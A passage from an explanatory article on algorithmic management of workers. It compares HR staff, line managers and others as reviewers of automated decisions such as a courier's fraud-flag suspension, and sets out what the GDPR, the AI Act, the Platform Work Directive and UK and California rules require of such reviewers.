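# Who should review algorithmic decisions about workers, and what the reviewer must be able to do

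## Decisions that software makes about workers, and where a person can check them

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do, wholly or partly, what managers do: hire, assign work, monitor, rate, discipline and dismiss. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues introduced the term in 2015 to describe how ride-hailing platforms oversee drivers who are not conventionally employed. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025) describes how ordinary employers then adopted the same methods, helped by cheaper computing and the growth of remote work during the Covid-19 pandemic.

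A wrong score can lead to someone losing their job, so many laws now require a person to check the result. The laws require this person to have competence, training and authority, but don't specify who it should be. A line manager, a union representative and a software engineer would bring different knowledge and interests to the same case.

Riso and colleagues, writing for Eurofound, the EU's research agency for living and working conditions, separate software that follows fixed "if-then" rules from software that learns patterns from past data and produces a probability. An auditor can usually trace rule-based software line by line, but software that learns is harder to follow and may change as new data come in. They also separate full automation, where the software acts by itself, from partial automation, where it recommends an action to a manager. Delivery and ride-hailing platforms tend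 to use full automation in real time, while software in offices, shops and warehouses more often supports existing managers.

### One decision from start to finish

A hypothetical delivery firm has 1,000 couriers, who receive their orders through an app. The firm uses software from a vendor (a company that builds software and sells it to employers) to detect fraud, mainly orders that a courier marks as delivered but the customer never receives.

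The app first collects the position of the courier's phone, the time of each pick-up and drop-off, and customer ratings and complaints. The software uses these to compute a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores indicating stronger suspicion. It then compares the score with a threshold, which the firm's managers set at 70 when they installed the system, and flags a courier who scores 71 but not one who scores 69. Depending on its settings, the software then either suspends the account at once or puts the courier's name in a queue with a recommendation to suspend. Platforms call the suspension or closing of an account "deactivation", and it leaves the worker without access to work. The courier may learn of it from a short message about "unusual activity", or only by failing to log in.

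An error at any step carries over to the next. If a phone loses its signal between tall buildings, the app may place the courier two streets from the customer's door. The distance then counts as evidence of fraud in the courier's score, and the message the courier receives doesn't show that the problem began with a lost signal.

Unlike a suspension, a rejection in hiring often has no identifiable moment. Software may rank the applicants, after which a recruiter reads the files from the top and gives the last tenth little attention. A person has taken part, yet nobody decided to reject the people at the bottom. *Regulating algorithmic management* (2023), a set of proposals for lawmakers by legal scholars, uses a case of this kind to show how hard it is to say which decisions are "solely" automated. It points out that dismissal is easier in this respect, since employment law already needs a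 date for it to work out pay and notice.

### Three places where a person can enter

In sign-off review, a person checks the flag before the suspension takes effect. This is what most people mean by a "human in the loop", although they also use the phrase loosely for any human check. Appeal review happens after the decision, if the worker contests it. System oversight is periodic checking of how the software treats the whole workforce rather than any single case.

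The three reviews differ in what the reviewer sees. At sign-off, the delivery firm's reviewer sees every flag and can stop a mistake before it costs anyone a day's pay, but often knows only what the software has recorded. On appeal, the reviewer also hears from the courier, but by then the courier has lost income, and couriers who do not complain never reach the reviewer. Someone who reviews a year of flags might notice that a third come from one district with poor phone reception, a pattern the other two reviewers could not easily spot from single cases. However, finding that pattern does little to help a courier who needs an account restored within days.

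Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a professor of law at Oxford, has a similar scheme. *Should we ban automated decisions?* (Adams-Prassl 2025) distinguishes humans "before", "after" and "above" the loop from the familiar human in it. He and four co-authors developed the scheme in the 2023 proposals. Their human in the loop carries out sign-off review. They would require this only for terminating employment, arguing that people who must approve a large share of all decisions will tire and start to rubber-stamp them. (EU law on platform work is broader and also covers suspensions.) The human after the loop carries out appeal review, in which the worker gets a written explanation, can discuss the facts with a competent person who has authority, and can have a wrong decision corrected. The human above the loop carries out system oversight, for which they propose yearly impact assessments involving worker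 representatives.

"The human before the loop" means that workers and their representatives have a say in the design, purchase and settings of a system. It matches none of the three kinds of review, because at that stage there is no decision to check. Most employers buy the software ready-made, but they usually adapt it before or while they introduce it, and the 2023 proposals would create rights of consultation at that point. At the delivery firm, this is when somebody picks the threshold of 70. A threshold of 80 might spare more innocent couriers than a diligent reviewer could, while letting more fraud through, and whoever reviews the flags afterwards has to work with the threshold already chosen.

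### Two ways in which a check can fail

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer who has seen the software get nine cases right will look less hard at the tenth. The reviewer also sees the score first, and a customer's complaint reads differently under the words "high risk" than it would alone. This can happen even to diligent and fair-minded reviewers, and experiments can measure how often it does.

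Symbolic review is a check in which a person is present but has no real influence on the result. The fault lies with the organisation, which may give the reviewer no power to override (to reject or change what the software produced), or may grant that power formally but allow only forty seconds per case. European data protection authorities have long refused to count such a check as human involvement. In guidance that Adams-Prassl reproduces, they ask for oversight that is more than "a token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

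Lack of authority and deference to the software can occur separately. A sceptical, careful reviewer who cannot override the software is still performing a symbolic review, and one with full authority may approve whatever the score suggests. The two problems are difficult to tell apart from outside because both leave a person's name beneath the software's recommendation.

### How common these systems are

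The OECD brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* offers the best comparison between countries. For the survey behind it, the polling company Ipsos interviewed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries in the summer of 2024. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

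These totals don't show how much countries differ in what firms use the tools for. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports from the full OECD study that 67% of US firms have software that penalises workers for poor performance, compared with 4% in the four European countries and 1% in Japan. The OECD's brief prints only a combined rate of 14%. Stan's figures also average 14% if each of the six countries counts equally, which is some reassurance about such a wide gap. Monitoring differs similarly, with 55% of US firms tracking the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails, compared with 6% of European firms. Stan says the OECD attributes the gap to regulation. The brief is more cautious about why firms avoid the more consequential tools, and mentions social dialogue and the attitudes of firms and workers as well as the law.

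The managers in the survey were fairly content with the tools, and 60% thought their own decisions had improved. But nearly two-thirds of those who use the tools had at least one worry. The most common, at 28%, was that it was unclear who is accountable when a decision is wrong. And 27% said they could not follow the software's logic, though many firms would pick these managers as reviewers.

A newer survey, a short opinion poll (Flash Eurobarometer) that the European Commission published on 14 October 2026, covers smaller firms in the EU. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42% of the small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies in the poll use AI or algorithmic management, and another 21% plan to. The 42% includes uses other than managing staff, such as chatbots that answer customers. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust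 in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 36% of the users apply the tools to monitoring performance and productivity, and 30% to planning and staff scheduling. EUbusiness gives these figures as shares of all the companies interviewed, but they must be shares of users, because the same list has 47% for customer service, which is more than the 42% of companies that use the tools at all. On that reading, about 15% of the companies in the poll monitor performance with such tools.

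Other studies give lower figures. Desmarais (2025) reports for Euronews that a quarter of European workplaces automate managers' decisions, according to a study for the Commission. In a survey of more than 70,000 workers published by the European Commission (2025), 37% said that employers use AI and other tools to monitor working hours. Riso and colleagues explain that the surveys measure different things. The OECD counts any firm that provides one of 15 kinds of software, including a plain rota program, whereas the workers' survey covered management tasks that run with little or no human input. The OECD's 79% is therefore best treated as an upper figure for how many firms have some tool, and is a poor guide to how many workers face an automated sanction.

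In the October poll, some 90% of the companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. This may be the poll's most important result for the question of review. If it is accurate, most of these firms already have a person at the point where a sign-off review would take place. The poll cannot establish whether that person ever changes anything, because an employer whose managers approve every recommendation within seconds could truthfully give the same answer.

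### One flagged courier

Suppose the delivery firm's software flags 100 of the 1,000 couriers for suspension every month, and 20 of those 100 have done nothing wrong. These 20 are false flags, cases in which the software wrongly marks a worker for adverse treatment. Over a year, there are 240 false flags.

If the software misses nobody who is cheating, it has still sorted 980 of the 1,000 couriers correctly, and the vendor may advertise 98% accuracy. But a flagged courier has a one in five chance of being innocent. A reviewer who approves every flag will be right 80 times out of 100, and a record like that encourages automation bias. A reasonable number of overrides is also weak evidence of careful review, because a reviewer who rejected 20 flags at random would on average clear four innocent couriers and let 16 guilty ones go back to work.

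To do better than chance, the reviewer has to investigate. Suppose one of the 100 has a score of 74. Three customers in two weeks reported that their food never came, and each time the phone was about 150 metres from the address when the courier marked the order as delivered.

The reviewer would first want to know whether the record is true, which requires the raw position data. Riso and colleagues note that some platform workers fake their GPS position, but phones also lose their signal, and a summary such as "location mismatch: 3" could result from either. A position that jumps about from second to second would suggest bad reception, while one that stays perfectly still for ten minutes would be more suspicious.

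The next thing to check is how the software turned the record into a 74. Perhaps the score would fall to 55 without the position data, which would mean the suspicion depends entirely on the phone. If the software uses fixed rules, somebody can see this by reading the rules. If it uses a model that learned from past cases, somebody has to rerun the calculation with the input changed, which may require the vendor's help.

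Much of what matters will not be in the data. The three customers may live in the same tower block, where the lobby is locked and couriers leave the bags with a porter. The courier and colleagues who deliver there would know this, but the reviewer will learn it only by asking, and only if the courier is willing to talk. It would also help to know whether other couriers have been flagged at that address. The reviewer needs records on the whole workforce to check this, and a courier who appeals alone does not have them.

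Once the facts are clear, the reviewer must still judge whether suspension is warranted or a warning would be enough, given the contract, the law and how the firm handled earlier cases. If the flag was false, the courier needs the account back. Someone must also correct the position data, or the same error will affect next week's score and produce the same flag.

So the reviewer of a single case may need to read technical records, know the streets, win the trust of a worker under suspicion, apply employment rules and overrule a system the employer has paid for. Few people can do all of that. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) want EU law to guarantee workers an "independent human review", so the reviewer would also need some distance from the employer who chose the software. Candidates inside the firm include HR staff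 and line managers, trade union representatives and members of works councils (bodies that employees elect and that have legal rights to information and consultation), and the data engineers and data scientists who understand how the score is produced. The other candidates are people from outside the firm.

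## What the law requires of the person who checks

The delivery firm in the example must choose someone to review the flagged courier's case. If it operates in the EU, up to three laws apply to that choice: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive. Britain and California have their own rules. None of these rules mentions a job title for the reviewer. They differ mainly in when an employer needs a reviewer and in what protects a reviewer whose findings the employer dislikes.

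### Data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Losing a job or a platform account counts as such an effect. An employer may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the worker, if EU or national law allows it, or if the worker explicitly consents. Employers can seldom rely on consent, because regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse it. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must let the worker obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

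So if someone at the delivery firm checks the flag before the suspension (sign-off review), the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If nobody does, the article applies, and one of its safeguards lets the courier ask for a person to review the suspension afterwards (appeal review).

This gives employers a motive to put somebody at the sign-off stage without caring much what that person does. The European data protection authorities tried to rule out the most superficial reviews in guidelines they finished in February 2018, the source of the "token gesture" test that Adams-Prassl reproduces. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, including, on appeal, anything the worker adds. A reviewer at the delivery firm who saw only "location mismatch: 3" would probably fail this test, since the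 raw position data exist and bear directly on whether the courier cheated. The guidelines are not law, but the authorities that wrote them also enforce the GDPR, and Dutch courts have assessed Uber's reviewers in much the same way.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder still for companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a score can itself be the automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. It is still unsettled how far this ruling applies to an employer that computes its own scores.

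Article 22 specifies little else about the reviewer. It lets the worker demand human intervention "on the part of the controller", the organisation that decides how to use the data. Here the controller is the employer, so the reviewer acts for the employer. Neither the article nor the guidelines' test sets a minimum for the reviewer's training or time, or protects a reviewer who overrules the software more often than the employer would like.

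In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The change would let a firm rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the package would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. The GDPR amendments were still a proposal in mid-November 2026.

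### The AI Act

The AI Act classifies software as high-risk if employers use it to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. A fraud score that can lead to a courier losing their account would very likely qualify. The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that builds a system and the employer that uses it.

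Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

Article 26(2) requires deployers (organisations that use a system), including employers, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as worded on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The Act does not define support. It could reasonably include time, technical help and backing from senior managers, but an employer could also take it to mean only access to a help desk.

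Each part has limited use without the other. If the vendor's screen shows only a score of 74, even a well-trained reviewer cannot tell that it would fall to 55 without the position data. And an excellent screen won't help if the firm assigns the review to someone whose bonus depends on clearing the queue.

Article 26 also leaves employers free to organise their own resources and activities when they put the vendor's oversight measures into practice. Of the rules compared here, this comes closest to explicitly letting the employer choose the reviewer. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but the Act does not require this for dismissals.

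The Act has two gaps that matter for workers. It gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision, but no right to have a person reconsider the decision. It also covers only AI, and Aloisi and De Stefano point out that some algorithmic management tools fall outside its definition of AI. If the delivery firm replaced its score with a fixed rule that suspends anyone with three complaints and three location mismatches, the courier would still be locked out, but the Act would probably not apply.

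Neither article is binding yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July lawmakers adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027. This regulation is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and is separate from the pending GDPR package. According to its preamble, in the text from the Council of the EU (2026), the date was moved because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. The regulation also softened the general duty to support the AI literacy of staff but left Article 26(2) unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms. A warehouse worker dismissed with the help of software in March 2027 will therefore have to rely on the GDPR and national employment law.

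### The Platform Work Directive

The fullest rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It applies to companies that organise work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or to take or support decisions about them. An employer can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a real human check, but a platform can't avoid the directive that way, because the directive also covers systems that only recommend decisions. It applies whether the system uses AI or follows fixed rules.

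Several people at the delivery firm would have duties under it, and the directive specifies some of them much more closely than others.

Platforms must employ enough staff to oversee the systems and evaluate their effects, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority they need, including authority to override automated decisions. Unlike the other laws here, Article 10 also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. Without that protection, a firm that cannot openly forbid overrides could still decline to renew the contract of a reviewer who keeps clearing couriers, because those decisions cost it money and embarrass it.

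Only one sentence covers the person who takes the decision itself. It requires any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or one of equivalent harm, to be "taken by a human being", but it does not require that person to have any competence, training or authority. A government could reasonably apply the requirements for overseers to this person, because someone who signs off suspensions is overseeing individual decisions. But a platform might argue that overseers are the people who carry out the periodic evaluations, and that any employee may take the decision.

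After a decision is made, Article 11 gives the courier a right to an explanation and to a contact person to discuss the facts and reasons with. The contact person must also have competence, training and authority, but the protection from reprisal in Article 10 does not expressly extend to them. The courier, or a representative acting for the courier where national law allows, can then ask the platform to review the decision. Although the article is titled "Human review", the paragraph on requests places the duty on the platform and does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the decision.

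The deadlines are tight, and one is ambiguous. If the firm suspends the courier on 1 March, it must give written reasons by that day. If the courier requests a review on 10 March, the firm has until 24 March to reply. But if a decision has infringed the worker's rights, the firm must rectify it within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision". If "the decision" means the suspension, the firm must correct it by 15 March, nine days before it has to answer the request. If it means the outcome of the review, the courier could wait until early April. National laws will have to settle which meaning applies.

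If the firm can't rectify the decision, it must offer compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the software or no longer using it.

The directive also requires platforms to oversee their systems by evaluating, at least every two years, how individual decisions affect workers. Platforms must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation and send them the results. Data protection authorities enforce most of these rules, with fines up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

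Article 11 does not apply to self-employed people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation, which has its own complaint procedure for traders who reach consumers through a platform. Article 10, which requires a human decision, still covers them.

EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. The number of the 27 that met the deadline is still to be confirmed, and some may have missed it, because governments have often been late with EU labour law. A delay matters to couriers because a directive binds governments, and a worker generally can't rely on it directly against a private company. In a country without a national law, a courier's lawyer could ask a court to read existing law in line with the directive, or claim damages from the state, but neither would get an account back quickly. Governments may also go beyond the directive's minimum,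 so a reviewer's legal position may differ even between countries that met the deadline.

### Britain and California

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Act does not define the phrase further, but it lets ministers do so by regulation.

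The Act also permits more automation than EU law does. Unless sensitive data such as health or ethnicity is involved, a British firm can generally let software make serious decisions as long as the firm informs the person, hears their side, and lets them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A British version of the delivery firm could probably suspend couriers automatically and use its reviewers only for those who complain. Whether a person reviews a suspension would then depend largely on how clearly the firm tells couriers that they may object.

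British employers must look to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, for a fuller description of the reviewer. In its guidance on AI and data protection, first issued in 2020, the regulator expects reviewers to check a recommendation actively rather than apply it routinely. They should weigh it against all the available input data and other relevant factors, and they need the authority and competence to go against it. The guidance predates the Act. It shows how the regulator has understood meaningful involvement, but any guidance on the new provisions takes priority.

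California defines human involvement in its regulations on automated decision-making technology, which the state's privacy agency adopted in 2025. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, including hiring, allocating work, setting pay, promoting, suspending and dismissing, must comply from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and a business falls outside them only if its human involvement meets three conditions. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, analyse the output together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

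A manager with full authority who approves each recommendation in forty seconds would meet the condition on authority but fail the one on analysis. On paper, the definition therefore covers both ways a check can fail, though proving what a reviewer did in those forty seconds is a separate problem.

The rules cover only larger businesses and those that handle or sell a great deal of personal data. These businesses must generally tell people about the technology and let them opt out. For a suspension or dismissal, they don't have to offer the opt-out if the worker can appeal to a human reviewer who has authority to overturn the decision.

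### What the employer still decides

The table sets out what each law requires of the reviewer, with the GDPR read together with the 2018 guidelines.

| Rule | Binding on employers | Competence | Power | Protection from reprisal | Left to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Since May 2018 | Competent to change the decision; considers all relevant data | Authority to change the decision | None | Who, training, time |
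| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | From 2 December 2027 | Competence, training and support | Authority; can override or stop the system | None | Who, time, what "support" means |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Through national law, due 2 December 2026 | Competence and training | Authority, including to override | Yes, for overseers | Who, time per case, whether the same person reviews an appeal |
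| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Since February 2026 | Not defined | "Meaningful" involvement, not defined | None | Nearly everything, subject to the regulator's guidance |
| California regulations | From 1 January 2027 | Can interpret the output; analyses it and other information | Authority to make or change the decision | None | Who, training, time |

An HR officer, a line manager or an engineer could meet the requirements in any row of the table, and so could an outside contractor if the employer gave them the necessary authority. A union representative could too, but only if the employer agreed, because the employer appoints the reviewer under all of these laws. None of the laws expressly prohibits a firm from choosing the manager who set the threshold at 70, or from sending the appeal to the person who signed off the suspension. Aloisi and De Stefano's call for an "independent"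 review goes beyond what any of the five laws requires.

There is a fair argument for not specifying the reviewer's profession in law. The same rules apply to a firm with six employees and no HR department and to one with 60,000, and reviewing a rejected job application requires different knowledge from reviewing a fraud flag. If the law named HR managers, a firm could also comply by giving someone that title, whether or not they were able to review the decision.

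The lack of any rule on time is harder to defend. At forty seconds each, one reviewer could clear the delivery firm's 100 flags a month in 67 minutes. At an hour each, a modest allowance for obtaining position data and speaking to the courier, they would take 100 hours, well over half of a full-time job. The Platform Work Directive comes closest to a rule by requiring "sufficient human resources", which an inspector could cite against forty-second reviews. Where the directive doesn't apply, an inspector would have to argue that so short a check cannot be competent or meaningful. That argument is plausible, but it still lets the employer decide how long a review should take and defend the choice later.

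### Proposals for all employers

Most workers whose employers use these systems do not work for platforms, and EU politicians have argued for the past year over whether to give them similar rights. In December 2025 the European Parliament adopted a resolution, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, with eleven recommendations for a new law. According to the Parliament's summary, the vote was 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions.

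In its adopted resolution, which is not binding, Parliament requested "a proposal" without specifying its form. One of the treaty articles cited as a legal basis allows the EU to set minimum standards for working conditions only through directives. Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, is therefore right in substance to describe the request as a call for a directive. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, gave a different account, reporting that members had removed a call for a legislative initiative after opposition led by the centre-right.

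Parliament's resolution borrows from the rules for platforms in its recommendations on reviewers. The people responsible for oversight should have competence, training and authority to override decisions, and employers should tell workers who they are. A human should always take decisions to hire, dismiss, discipline, change pay or renew a contract, and those decisions should be open to human review. This list is longer than the Platform Work Directive's, which does not mention hiring. The resolution also warns against automation bias and against treating oversight as a formality. But its recommendation on oversight leaves out the directive's protection of overseers from reprisal. It does call for protection at least equivalent to existing EU law, which might cover reprisal, but reviewers worried about their jobs would want that protection stated more explicitly.

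In DigitalEurope's *Joint statement on the European Parliament's INL on AI at work* (2025), business groups urged members to reject the recommendations, arguing that the AI Act, the GDPR and existing labour law already provide a comprehensive framework. This isn't convincing with regard to the reviewer, because the AI Act's requirements will not apply for another year, and even then they will not cover software based on simple rules or protect a reviewer from the employer. The business groups have a better point about overlap, since a platform that uses AI will have to satisfy three differently worded descriptions of the reviewer. Pape reports that the European Trade Union Confederation wants legislation based on what it calls the "human in control principle".

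The Commission replied to Parliament in March 2026. According to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026), it repeated its general commitment to answer such requests with a legislative act, but was vague about the content and stressed the need to avoid duplicating existing law. It plans to do this through the Quality Jobs Act, which also covers subcontracting and health and safety. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) records that 12 trade unions and 22 employer organisations took part in the first round of consultation. The second round closed on 28 September.

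Drafts had leaked by early December. Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026) reports that the draft would ban dismissal by algorithm and let unions request reviews of flawed systems, with compensation for harm. Euronews' French version, *IA au travail* (2026), calls it a draft directive. The ban would require a human decision-maker in ordinary firms, as Article 10 does on platforms, and employers would again have to work out who that should be. The unions' right concerns oversight of systems and would not replace an individual courier's appeal.

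The Quality Jobs Act is not yet law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work*, writes that Politico saw three undated drafts, which differed on exemptions from a ban on processing workers' brain data, and that the text could still change. As of 9 December 2026, the Commission had not adopted the act and planned to do so on 15 December. Even then it would only be a proposal, which Parliament and the national governments would have to negotiate. If it is a directive, each country would also have to turn it into national law. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal in December 2021 to the deadline for national laws. At the same pace, the Quality Jobs Act would reach workplaces at the end of 2031.

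## The case for HR staff and line managers

Because the law leaves the choice to employers, most will probably pick someone who already manages people. In the October poll, nine in ten companies said that people take the decisions, and in an ordinary firm those people are mostly line managers and HR staff. They already have the authority to warn, suspend or dismiss, so the firm doesn't have to create a new power and get everyone to respect it. They know the disciplinary procedure and often the worker's circumstances, and they can ask the worker what happened. If the decision is wrong, they have to defend it to their superiors or a tribunal, and perhaps to the worker's colleagues.

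Patrick Briône of the Involvement and Participation Association makes much the same case in a policy paper for Acas, the public body that helps to settle employment disputes in Britain. (Acas notes in the paper that the views are his own.) He recommends that line managers use algorithms for advice but not be replaced by them, and that "a human manager should always have final responsibility" for decisions at work. The effect of an algorithm's output can depend heavily on the manager who receives it. Briône gives the example of software that identifies poor performers, which a good manager might use to offer them extra support and a bad one to get rid of the bottom 10%.

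CEC European Managers, a confederation that represents managers, also emphasises judgement. It argues that numbers cannot always measure creativity or collaboration, and that managers influence how a firm configures its systems and gives feedback. The confederation has an interest in saying so, but there is evidence from warehouses that managers know things that are missing from the data.

For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) spent two years studying Amazon's warehouses through workers' online communities and interviews with 16 workers in the United States. Hand scanners count how many items a worker handles per hour, and workers who fall short of the expected rate risk discipline or dismissal. But the scanners only track tasks such as stowing, picking and packing, so someone who restocks workstations or clears away empty containers produces no scans. One interviewee,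 who trained colleagues, had to enter a code by hand because the computer would otherwise have shown no work. A manager told another interviewee that managers entered some tasks manually.

A manager on the warehouse floor can explain a gap that would look like idleness to someone who had only the record. But workers then depend on managers remembering to enter the explanation. Cheon and Erickson interviewed no managers, and their study doesn't measure how often managers forget.

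HR staff can make similar corrections. During the pandemic, Amazon's system for handling personal leave jammed and sent workers a "blizzard of job-abandonment notices". In an article carried by SHRM, the American professional body for HR, human resources and warehouse employees said staff had scrambled to save those workers' jobs. An outsider might have recognised the mistake just as quickly, but would have had to find somebody inside the company to reverse it.

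The argument about responsibility is clearest when no manager takes part in the decision. *People analytics in the workplace*, by the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, describes a dispute in which a dismissed Amazon worker alleged that the company had punished legally protected activity. To show that it had been objective, Amazon replied that its system generated all productivity warnings and termination notices "automatically with no input from supervisors". AlgorithmWatch answers that Amazon's managers had set the benchmarks. And if supervisors had no input, the worker could not ask any of them to explain the decision.

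### What each could establish about the courier

Suppose the delivery firm has 20 district managers, each responsible for 50 couriers, and one HR officer for the whole firm. Either the district manager or the HR officer could review the courier who scored 74.

The district manager may know, or could find out with one phone call, that the tower block keeps its lobby locked and that couriers leave food with the porter. The manager may also know that this courier has worked for three years without trouble. However, the firm probably judges district managers on late deliveries and customer complaints, which are close to the numbers that produced the flag. The manager may therefore decide for reasons unrelated to whether the courier stole the food. Suspending this courier is an easy way to bring complaints down when plenty of others are available, but on a wet Friday with too few, the manager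 has a reason to clear any courier who has been flagged.

The HR officer has less at stake in the district's figures. The officer can check whether the firm gave other couriers a warning for the same thing, hold a proper meeting and keep a record of what the courier says. HR files might also show that the courier filed a grievance against the district manager last month, a fact the manager may not mention. But an HR officer who has never delivered a meal could read "location mismatch: 3" as three separate pieces of evidence, even though one locked door caused all three mismatches.

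| To be established | District manager | HR officer |
|---|---|---|
| Can couriers get past the lobby? | Probably knows, or can ask the porter | Has to ask someone who knows the building |
| Did the phone lose its signal? | May know where reception is poor, but needs help with the raw data | Needs help with the raw data |
| What would the score be without the position data? | Cannot tell without technical help | Cannot tell without technical help |
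| How did the firm treat similar cases? | Knows only the district's cases | Can compare cases across the firm |
| Do the contract and the law allow suspension? | Knows the basic rules | Knows them well, or can ask a lawyer |

The workload also differs. At an hour per case, each district manager would spend about five hours a month reviewing five flags, while a single HR officer would spend 100 hours reviewing all of them. Only one of each manager's five flags would be false, so a manager who approved everything would make about one mistake a month and might never find out. The HR officer would see all 20 false flags and have a better chance of noticing what they have in common.

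A firm could have the district manager find out what happened at the tower block and the HR officer decide what to do about it. In its code of practice on discipline, Acas already asks British employers to give these two tasks to different people in misconduct cases where practicable. This would deal with some of the manager's conflict of interest, but there would still be nobody who can analyse how the score was produced.

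This case is weaker on platforms, because a self-employed courier may have no line manager or HR department, only an app and a support desk. Uber assigned reviews to a specialist risk team whose members did not manage the drivers concerned.

### Too little skill with data

AlgorithmWatch lists questions that firms should answer before they adopt this kind of software, including whether their HR managers have the technical skills to assess how explainable and fair it is. AlgorithmWatch also recommends training HR professionals, which suggests that it doesn't expect every firm's HR managers to have these skills already.

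The OECD survey offers some evidence on managers' skills, although it didn't test them. About 60% of managers said the tools had increased their need for analytical skills, such as interpreting data and solving problems, while 3% said the tools had reduced it. A greater need doesn't prove that managers lack these skills, but among American firms that had not adopted the tools, a lack of skills was the second most common reason for not doing so, after cost. Briône wants employers to train line managers to understand algorithms and to use the growing amount of data they receive. The survey can't settle the matter, because it covered mid-level managers and HR officers may be better or worse prepared.

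Defenders of HR can cite AlgorithmWatch's own work in reply. It calls the idea that only experts can understand these systems "a useful myth", which lets companies avoid responsibility for the results. Much of what justifies a system has little to do with mathematics. An HR officer with no training in statistics can ask why the firm set the threshold at 70, why it treats a distance of 150 metres as suspicious, and whether anyone checked the flags against what couriers said. If the answers are poor, the officer has grounds to distrust the score without knowing how to calculate it.

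Sensible questioning works better for judging the system than for judging the courier. It cannot show whether the phone's position jumped about or stayed perfectly still. Somebody has to extract the raw data and know what a lost signal looks like. HR staff could learn to read such a record, or the firm could give them a technician to call. Otherwise, they can only accept the summary or reject it on a hunch.

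The OECD figures also partly support the case for managers. About a third (32%) reported a greater need for social skills, including active listening, empathy and conflict resolution. A reviewer needs these skills to get an honest account from a courier who expects to lose their job, and HR staff have more practice at this than most other possible reviewers.

### Unclear logic and unclear responsibility

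Two of the managers' most common worries in the OECD survey, unclear accountability and software whose logic they could not follow, bear directly on their fitness to review. The share who don't understand the software may be higher than the survey suggests, because managers could report only the problems they had noticed, and a manager who confidently misreads a score doesn't know there is a problem to report. Stan adds that the survey covered only workplaces with at least 20 people, which leaves out small firms where the owner is often both line manager and HR department.

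An employer can fix unclear accountability fairly easily by naming the person who decides, as Briône recommends, and managers can reasonably count this in their favour. Nearly 90% of managers in the survey said their firm already had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, software audits, an ethics officer or a complaints channel, and almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers. The OECD says more research is needed on how well these measures work.

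Naming a manager, however, does not help that manager understand the score. It could even make the manager's position worse. A district manager who approves a courier's suspension based on an unexplained score of 74 takes the blame if the courier turns out to be innocent, while the people who built and bought the software may never hear of the case.

### What managers would have to learn

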